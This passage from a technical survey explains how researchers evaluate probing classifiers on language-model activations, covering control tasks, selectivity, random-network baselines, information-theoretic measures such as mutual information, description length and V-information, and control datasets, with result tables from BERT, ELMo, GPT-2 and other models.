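On the sentiment task, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the vectors for the individual tokens and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing therefore doesn't separate what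 the network computes from what was already in its input. The sentiment test used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

The comparison measures different things depending on which weights are randomised. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of pythia-160m, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and one on the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did somewhat better than those on the random layers, and clearly better by the end of the network. This supports the claim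 that the trained layers add spatial information, but a good part of what the probe finds was already in the token vectors.

### How a control task works

Using a random network as a baseline changes the activations but keeps the task the same. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead kept the trained network's activations and gave the probe a second task with the same inputs and possible answers as the real one but meaningless labels.

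A control task depends on the distinction between word types and word tokens. "Dog" is one word type, and each occurrence of it in a text is a token. For every word type v in the vocabulary, Hewitt and Liang pick a label C(v) at random, independently of all the others. Every token of that type then has this label, whatever sentence it is in. For a sentence of words x₁ to x_T, the correct answers are

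C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T)

In the part-of-speech version, C(v) is one of the 45 tags, so "dog" might always count as an adverb, "cat" as a determiner and "quickly" as a plural noun. Hewitt and Liang draw the tags with the same frequencies as in the real data, so that neither task is easier just because one answer is more common.

A probe can do well on this task only by memorising. The labels are independent, so learning that "dog" is an adverb doesn't help with "cat", and no grammatical regularity connects the words that share a label. The network had no access to these labels in training, so it can't have learned them. The probe has to identify the word from the activation and then recall that word's label. Even with perfect memorisation, its accuracy is limited to the share of test tokens whose word type also occurred in the probe's training data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

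Dependency edges need a slightly different control task. In the real task, the probe receives a word and has to pick out its parent, the word it is attached to in the syntax tree. The possible answers are positions in the sentence, so a fixed random answer such as "word 12" would make no sense in a five-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. The evaluation of the real task leaves out the root, such as "chased" in "the dog chased a cat", because it has no parent in the sentence.

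| Word | Real parent | Random rule for this word type | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | dog | last word | cat |
| dog | chased | itself | dog |
| a | cat | first word | the |
| cat | chased | itself | cat |

### Selectivity

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it mainly on the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers, with about 40,000 training sentences. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

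The MLP is very slightly more accurate, but it can also learn an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so it could have reached much of its 97.3% without any help from what ELMo has learned about grammar. The linear probe is almost as accurate and less able to memorise, so its score is better evidence about the activations. But the linear probe still gets 71.2% on random labels, so it too has memorised a great deal, perhaps partly because a few very common words make up a large share of any text.

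Hewitt and Liang then tried several ways of limiting the probes. The most popular was dropout, which sets a random share of the values to zero at each training step. In the table, "chosen" means the setting they picked by hand to combine high accuracy with high selectivity. The simplest probe for dependency edges is bilinear. It multiplies each coordinate of the first word's activation by each coordinate of the second's, and the pair's score is a weighted sum of these products.

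| Task | Probe | Setting | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | | 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| | | chosen | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| | MLP | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | | 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| | | chosen | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
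| | | 40% dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| | | chosen | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| | MLP | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | | 40% dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| | | chosen | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Dropout did not reliably help the MLP probes. It lowered their selectivity a little on parts of speech, and on dependency edges it raised selectivity by only 1.4 points for the MLP in the table. It helped the linear probe, and it helped the bilinear probe considerably. Researchers normally use dropout to stop a model from doing well on its training data and badly on new data. But a probe that has memorised a control task does well on both, because the same words recur in the test sentences with the same labels.

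Much smaller hidden layers worked better. Cutting the MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped on parts of speech, as Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest, but it badly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked best for the dependency MLP, but only at some penalty strengths. Even after this search, the linear and bilinear probes were the most selective.

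The MLP's negative selectivity on dependency edges means that it learned the random rules slightly better than the real syntax. Its 92.3% accuracy still has some value. The control task for edges is probably easier to memorise than the one for parts of speech, because it has only three rules to choose from rather than 45 tags, so selectivity values from different tasks are not directly comparable. The accuracy of the MLPs also suggests that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of the information about syntax, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may sometimes prefer an MLP for this reason.

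They also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten MLP probes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged a word like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the corpus labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combines them itself, which would make the tag partly the probe's own construction.

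### Comparing layers by selectivity

Earlier studies had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and added an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. The control accuracy in the table is the difference between the two figures they report.

| Linear probe, parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
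|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but the second scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. The ranking also changes for MLP probes on both tasks. It does not change for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, where the first layer also has higher selectivity, 6.7 to 6.2.

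Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer may be slightly more accurate because it relies more on word identity, even if the layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Hewitt and Liang are right to leave open which layer is better. The second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower control accuracy, since its accuracy on the real task is also lower. It could reflect a loss of information about words without any gain in information about grammar.

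The comparison with the untrained LSTM is more informative. Probes are only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained LSTM, but they can identify words much less easily from the second layer. To reach about the same accuracy there, a probe must be using something other than word identity, which is likely to be something ELMo learned. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might miss this and conclude that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

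These results led Hewitt and Liang to drop Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers and compare them instead to "craftspeople", whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. On this view, a probe's accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe, so researchers who report it should also report how much the probe could have done by itself.

### Whether control accuracy measures only the probe

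Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where random networks and control tasks lead to opposite conclusions. Their method uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in place of a separate classifier. GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by the word in question and predicts a special symbol that stands for the right label. Training adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens in front of the text and leaves GPT-2's own weights fixed. Li and colleagues compared this method with an MLP and a logistic regression at predicting parts of speech, using both the trained GPT-2 and one with random weights.

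| Method | Trained: real task | Trained: control task | Selectivity | Random: real task | Random: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, the prompt scores barely more than the 12.58% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, which suggests that the prompt can learn very little of the task by itself. But on the trained network it scores 74.48% on the control task, the highest of the three methods, which makes it the least selective.

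Li and colleagues responded by questioning the assumption that random labels ensure only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, they argue, control accuracy should be about the same whichever network the activations come from. When they replaced the trained network with the random one, control accuracy fell for all three methods, from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompt, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

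The objection is correct, but it only limits where selectivity is useful. The probe can learn the link between a word and its random label only from training, but how easily it can identify the word depends on the activations. Hewitt and Liang had relied on differences in how easily words can be identified when they compared the layers of ELMo. Selectivity works best for choosing between probes on the same activations, where the ease of identifying words is the same for all of them. A difference in selectivity between layers or networks has at least two possible causes.

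The random network is also an imperfect test of the prompt, because a prompt works through the network's own layers, while an ordinary probe only receives their output. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random layers may prevent the prefix from learning anything. If so, the low score does not show that the prefix would also fail to learn the task on the trained GPT-2. The 74.48% is direct evidence that it can memorise there. Baselines of this kind also vary widely with the set-up. An MLP probe scored 47.89% on the random GPT-2, but nearly 94% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM.

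Later researchers responded to the original worry in other ways, such as control functions, which alter the activations instead of the labels, and description length, which accounts for how hard the task is to learn.

### Control tasks for properties that do not belong to words

Control tasks suit part-of-speech probing because the main rival explanation there is that the probe memorises words. In Zhang and Bowman's data, the most common tag for each word is right 89.9% of the time, so a probe can get most of its accuracy by memorising those tags. The same method fails for properties of whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so if each had its own random label, nothing a probe memorised in training would help it on the test sentences. Every probe would score at chance on the control task, and selectivity would just be accuracy above chance.

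A researcher can get round this by using another recurring feature of the input that the probe might exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used token position. They studied two open-weight language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which wrote out their reasoning step by step before answering. Mehrafarin and Konstas took the activation at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. A linear probe had to predict this label from the activation.

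Averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen recovering activation a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so chance is 0.5.

These scores could be misleading, because activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe might only be estimating how far along the text it is. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite Hewitt and Liang in support of linear probes as simple enough not to learn the task themselves, although the 71.2% on random word labels supports this only in part. But they also trained control probes with the same design, using two kinds of control label:

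- In the origin control, all activations at the same position have one random label, for instance "recovering" for every activation at token 40. A probe can solve this only by working out the position.
- In the within-position control, the real labels change places at random among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the label no longer has any connection with the particular question. A probe can do better than chance only by predicting the success rate of each position.

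For LLaMA, the control probes averaged 0.615 on the origin control and 0.552 on the within-position control, giving selectivities of 0.836 − 0.615 = 0.221 and 0.836 − 0.552 = 0.284. For Qwen, the selectivities were 0.197 and 0.263. The within-position control addresses the worry about position more directly, because it measures whether the probe can tell apart activations from the same place in the text. Selectivity against it was positive for both models on all 25 tasks. The weakest case was Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the probe scored 0.524, close to chance and slightly below the origin control.

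The two controls make it unlikely that position explains the probes' success, but they don't rule out other explanations. If recovering activations also tended to occur on certain words, such as numbers, a probe could exploit that, and labels tied to position would not expose it. A researcher has to suspect a particular shortcut before designing a control task for it.

### Selectivity and use

A highly selective probe may still find information that the network does not use, because selectivity, like accuracy, does not measure anything the network does after the probed layer. Comparisons with random networks have the same limit. They can show that training made a property easier to extract, but this may be a side effect of something else. To test whether a network uses a property, researchers need an intervention, or control datasets that fix in advance which properties the network needs.

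Li and colleagues also intervened on GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. For each of five linguistic properties, they searched for the 96 heads that mattered most for predicting the property with a prompt, removed those heads, and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at its normal task of predicting text. The model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.42 with all heads in place and 6.94 after they removed 96 heads at random.

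| Property | Accuracy with a prompt | Loss after removing its heads |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.28 | 7.21 |
| Type of named entity | 93.81 | 7.64 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 90.54 | 7.39 |
| Type of phrase | 86.66 | 7.17 |
| Semantic role | 85.46 | 7.04 |

Parts of speech were the easiest property to predict, but removing the heads for them did less damage than removing the heads for named entities or for expressions that refer to the same thing. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much GPT-2 depends on each property. The damage is itself only rough evidence of that dependence. Removing two thirds of the heads does great damage whichever ones they are, and Li and colleagues point out that the heads for one property may also carry other information that the model needs.

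## What quantity a probe measures, in information theory

Hewitt and Liang favoured simple probes because a complex one may learn the task by itself. But in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They argued that probing should estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate of this quantity, called mutual information. But defining probing this way implies that a probe cannot show what a network has learned, so other researchers proposed different quantities.

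### Mutual information and the probe's bound

The entropy of a property Z is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A property with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the activation h reduces this uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The remaining uncertainty, H(Z | h), depends on the true probabilities p(z | h), which nobody knows, so researchers use the probe's probabilities, q(z | h), instead. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(z | h) over the correct labels, and most probes are trained to minimise it. For example, a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.81 has a cross-entropy of about 0.3 bits.

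Adding and subtracting log₂ p(z | h) splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = average of −log₂ p(z | h) + average of log₂ [p(z | h) / q(z | h)]
= H(Z | h) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never less than H(Z | h). It follows that

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

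Suppose H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.7 bits about the property. A better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits shows that they contain at least 0.9 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter, and it places the actual amount between 0.9 and 1 bit. In practice, the researcher measures cross-entropy on a limited test set, so the bound holds only up to sampling error.

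If a probe is meant to estimate mutual information, making it more complex cannot exaggerate the result, because its true cross-entropy cannot fall below the conditional entropy H(Z | h), however it is trained. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the property. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of learning a language. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the best.

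*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also ranks probes by their estimates of mutual information when searching for the coordinates that carry a property. However, it acknowledges that this ranking does not match the goal of finding where the network encodes the property.

### The data processing inequality

Alain and Bengio's lion example relied on the data processing inequality. For any input X and any function f,

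I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence does. If every sentence produces a different activation, the activations contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence, because an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the sentence from its activation. Pimentel and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same activation. If we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, the space of activations has infinitely more points than there are possible sentences, so two sentences are very unlikely to share one.

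This makes mutual information a poor measure of learning. A network with random weights would normally also give each sentence a different activation, and would then contain the same information as a trained one. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that a list assigning each sentence a unique whole number would contain the same information too. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that, under their definition, looking for syntax in a network's activations is "nonsensical" because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would measure only how well sentences determine the property, which is a fact about the language.

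### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates. A control task changes the labels, whereas their control function c changes the activation. It replaces a token's activation with a fixed vector for that word type, which removes all information about the context. They call the difference the gain:

gain = I(Z; h) − I(Z; c(h)) = H(Z | c(h)) − H(Z | h)

They estimated it by training one probe on the activations and another on the word-type vectors, then subtracting the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. The table gives some of their results for parts of speech, in bits. The activations come from a multilingual version of BERT, and the word-type vectors come from fastText, a method for training static word vectors.

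| Language | Entropy of the tags | Cross-entropy, fastText | Cross-entropy, BERT | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The estimated gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages tested. For grammatical relations between words, the estimated gain was positive in all eleven languages but never exceeded 12% of the labels' entropy.

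The true gain cannot be negative, because c(h) is computed from h, but an estimate of it can be. Each cross-entropy is too high by its own divergence term, and the two errors need not cancel. An estimated gain can therefore err in either direction, unlike the bound from a single probe. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. In Turkish, for instance, the probe had about 38,000 training words, and BERT's activations were apparently harder to learn from than fastText's vectors. Mutual information does not measure this difference in extractability. Pimentel and colleagues end by recommending that researchers rigorously define ease of extraction.

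### Whether control tasks and control functions are equivalent

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the formula for cross-entropy to defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction:

cross-entropy = H(Z) − I(Z; h) + KL(p‖q)

Because the data determine H(Z), a low cross-entropy can come from activations that contain a lot of information about the property, or from a probe that has learned the task well and so has a small divergence. These are separate terms in the formula, but a strong probe still does not overstate mutual information, because the divergence can only make the estimate too low.

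Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Subtracting the cross-entropy on the real task from the cross-entropy on the control task gives I(Z; h) plus a constant and an error, which is the difference between the two probes' divergence terms. The gain estimated with a control function has an error of the same form, so the two methods should favour the same probes.

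The argument assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, which is doubtful because an activation that identifies a word also determines its control label. Li and colleagues later raised the same objection to control tasks.

The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for identical rankings, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe the two criteria as in high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within either method gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18, but this shows only that all these rankings agree poorly.

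### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to predict a property as well as how accurate the predictions are. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of q, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ q bits. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total, called the description length, also includes the bits needed to specify the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary labels takes many more bits to specify than one that learns a simple rule.

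Their online code covers this cost without sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its initial weights and its training procedure, and divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Alice and Bob each train the probe on all the labels sent so far. They have the same data and the same procedure, so they end up with identical probes.
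4. Alice uses this probe to compress the next block, which it has not been trained on.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

Suppose there are 800 binary labels, which would take 800 bits to send uncompressed. The table compares two sets of activations. The probe learns quickly from one and slowly from the other, but reaches a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits per label on both.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Cost, fast learning | Cost, slow learning |
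|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 |
| Total | | 220 bits | 350 bits |

An ordinary probing experiment would measure only the final performance and show no difference, but the description length is 130 bits shorter for the activations from which the property is easier to learn.

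Voita and Titov applied the method to ELMo, using the part-of-speech task and the control task from Hewitt and Liang. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Online code, real task | Online code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
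| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on parts of speech, but the code for the random labels was 75% longer. Accuracy depended heavily on the probe's settings. For these vectors, it was higher on random labels in eight of ten settings, while the code was always shorter for parts of speech. The ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, but the ranking by code length did not. The first layer had the shorter code. Selectivity computed from the same table would rank the second layer higher (7.9 points against 5.6) because words are harder to identify from that layer.

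Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. That number of bits is the divergence between the distribution of the weights after training and a distribution chosen beforehand, called the prior. Training removes units that take more bits to encode than they save in encoding the labels. On ELMo's first layer, the trained probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for the control task. The real task therefore needed a much smaller probe, and Voita and Titov did not have to choose its size by hand.

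In a second experiment, they compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The part-of-speech probe was only 2.1 points more accurate on the trained first layer than on the random one. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained layer, 294,000 for the random layer and 462,000 for the word vectors alone. Mixing in neighbouring words, which even random layers do, therefore accounted for much of the reduction, and training the layers shortened the code by another 102,000 bits.

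Code length still depends on the researcher's choices. The variational code depends on the prior, and the online code depends on the probe's design, the training procedure and the amount of data. In the example with 800 labels, the entire 130-bit difference arises in the early blocks, so it would be a smaller share of the total if there were many more labels. Voita and Titov set the first block at 0.1% of the data, and this small size also weakens the theoretical guarantee, because the bound that Zhu and colleagues derived on the online code's error grows in proportion to the size of the dataset divided by the size of the first block.

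*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) also made the amount of data part of the definition. It measures the information that a learner with given prior beliefs can extract from the activations after seeing a given number of examples. This amount can rise as a network processes a sentence, and it can be negative if the activations make the learner's predictions worse. With very little data, learners overfitted BERT's activations and predicted worse than if they had ignored them. With unlimited data, the amount approaches mutual information, provided the learner can represent the true probabilities, so the 2020 argument for mutual information describes a limit that real probes do not reach.

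### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object to measuring ease of extraction with a single code length, because a researcher can choose a prior that favours a particular probe. They also reject choosing probes by accuracy alone or simplicity alone. With very simple linear probes, parts of speech were easier to predict from one-hot vectors, which identify only the word, than from BERT's activations, because such probes can use little beyond the word's identity.

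They therefore train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. For linear probes, one of their complexity measures is the rank of the weight matrix, the number of independent directions the probe uses. For MLP probes, they shuffle the labels and measure how many the probe can memorise in training. The area under the frontier, which they call the hypervolume, summarises the results for each set of activations, though they recommend showing the curve as well.

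This did not make part-of-speech tagging a useful probing task. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors gave more accurate linear probes than BERT at every level of complexity. In English, looking up each word's label in the training data was 86% accurate. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, and had their probes predict whole syntax trees instead. On this task, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also did best in three of the other four languages, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

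### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They restrict the observer to a set of predictors V, such as all linear probes, and define

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

where H_V(Z | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve with the activation, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can achieve without it. The difference is called V-information. If V contains every possible function, it equals mutual information.

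Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and V-information with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a reader without the key can learn almost nothing about the topic. Decrypting the message increases its V-information about the topic for that reader.

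The same thing can happen between two layers of a network. Take the earlier property of whether two coordinates have the same sign, and suppose each coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mutual information is then 1 bit. If V contains only linear probes, the V-information is zero, because any linear rule must get at least one combination wrong, which raises cross-entropy by at least as much as the rule lowers it on the others. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates, a linear probe can read the answer from the sign of the product, so the V-information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any.

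V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which Xu and colleagues describe as notoriously difficult to estimate for data with many dimensions. They prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information. For typical sets of predictors, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more complex sets.

Under this definition, linear probes and MLP probes measure different quantities, so neither is better in general. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. They reply to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing.

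Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this concept in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They point out that a mathematical problem with a single answer already contains all the information about that answer, so what matters is whether a model can extract it. They measure how much a language model improves with limited further training. Two versions of OLMo that both started at 3.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs after the same reinforcement learning. Because this training changes the model's weights, the result concerns what the model can learn to do as well as what is already in its activations.

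### Conditional probing

Even with V fixed, subtracting a baseline can hide what a layer contributes. Suppose a property has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The word vectors provide one bit, and the layer's activations provide only the other. Probes on the two sets of vectors do equally well, so subtracting one score from the other gives zero. But a probe that receives both can recover all 2 bits, which shows that the layer contributes 1 bit that the word vectors lack.

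Conditional probing measures this contribution. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the word vector joined to the activation, and another on the word vector joined to a string of zeros. The difference in performance estimates

I_V(h → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, h)

where B is the baseline, here the word vector. The layer is not penalised for losing information that the word vector still provides. With unlimited probes this would make no difference, because they could always recover the word from the activation.

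Conditional probing helps with Hewitt and Liang's question about ELMo, whose first layer gave higher accuracy on parts of speech but lower selectivity than its second. Using linear probes, Hewitt and colleagues found 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second with a simple subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing. The first layer still contributed slightly more, but half of the advantage found by subtraction came from information already in the word vectors.

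In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information declined in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information not available from the word vectors persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern across layers.

### Information and use

These quantities depend on the activations, the labels and the researcher's choice of probe, prior or amount of data, not on what the network does after the probed layer. They are therefore identical for the two small networks in the earlier worked example. Both networks' activations contain 1 bit of information about whether the subject is plural, and a linear probe can extract all of it, but only one network uses it.

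In V-information, "usable" means usable by the predictors in V, which the researcher chooses. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues suggest that simple probes may reveal whether information is structured so that later parts of a system could easily use it. A researcher could examine this for the next layer by choosing predictors that resemble it. High V-information would then show that the next layer could extract the property, but the layer's actual weights might not use it.

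If all the activations at a layer together contained no information about a property, the layers that compute only from those activations could not use any. But a probe cannot show that the mutual information is zero, because it gives only a lower bound on it.

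## Experiments that fix in advance what the network needs

A probe's score is easier to judge when the researcher already knows whether the network needs the property being probed. Usually nobody knows this about a property such as tense in a translation network. In a few studies, researchers have fixed the answer in advance, either by choosing training data in which a property is useless or by adding a known signal to the activations.

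### Training data in which a property never varies

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense is the same in every example, it can't help a network choose between the three answers. They call this selection a control dataset, and made two others, one in which the subject is always singular and one in which the object is. Unlike a control task, which changes the labels the probe learns, a control dataset changes the data the network learns from.

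They trained one copy of each network on a control dataset and another on the same number of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Then they froze both copies and trained an MLP probe on the tense and number tasks of Conneau and colleagues, in which the property does vary, memorising the relevant words does not help, and guessing scores 50%. One network added up word vectors. The others used a BiLSTM, a pair of LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions, and took the average, the maximum or the last of its activations.

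| Network | Tense: ordinary | Tense: control | Subject number: ordinary | Subject number: control | Object number: ordinary | Object number: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.36 | 82.20 | 76.55 | 75.69 | 75.49 | 74.38 |
| BiLSTM, average | 82.93 | 82.79 | 79.53 | 78.81 | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| BiLSTM, maximum | 81.14 | 81.04 | 78.56 | 79.51 | 74.79 | 72.44 |
| BiLSTM, last | 80.43 | 78.44 | 81.52 | 78.90 | 72.65 | 72.82 |

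Accuracy was lower after control training in ten of the twelve comparisons, but only by 0.8 points on average across all twelve. A researcher could not tell from a score of 82% for tense which kind of training the network had received. The networks with control training were about as good at inference as the others, or slightly better, on test pairs in which the property was constant.

Ravichander and colleagues selected the pairs in the control datasets with rules based on an automatic parser. These rules agree with the labels in the probing data on only 88% to 89% of sentences, so some pairs probably vary in tense or number. The selection also covers only one word per sentence, so the objects in the singular-subject dataset may still be plural. A network that needs the number of the object might record the number of the subject in the same way.

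Another limit is that a network may use a property it doesn't need. Suppose the network's last step adds up weighted coordinates, and one coordinate, z, records tense. If z is always 1 in training, a weight of 5 on z adds 5 to every score, and the constant b can cancel this exactly, so training need not bring the weight to zero. On a present-tense sentence, where z has a different value, the same weight would change the score. Control datasets therefore show that a property was useless during training, but they don't rule out that the trained network uses it.

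### Why a network keeps what it does not need

One reason is that the information was there before training on the task began. The networks in the table started from GloVe, a set of word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MultiNLI, probe accuracy on the averaged BiLSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number. Much of what a probe finds in an inference network may thus come from the earlier training of the word vectors.

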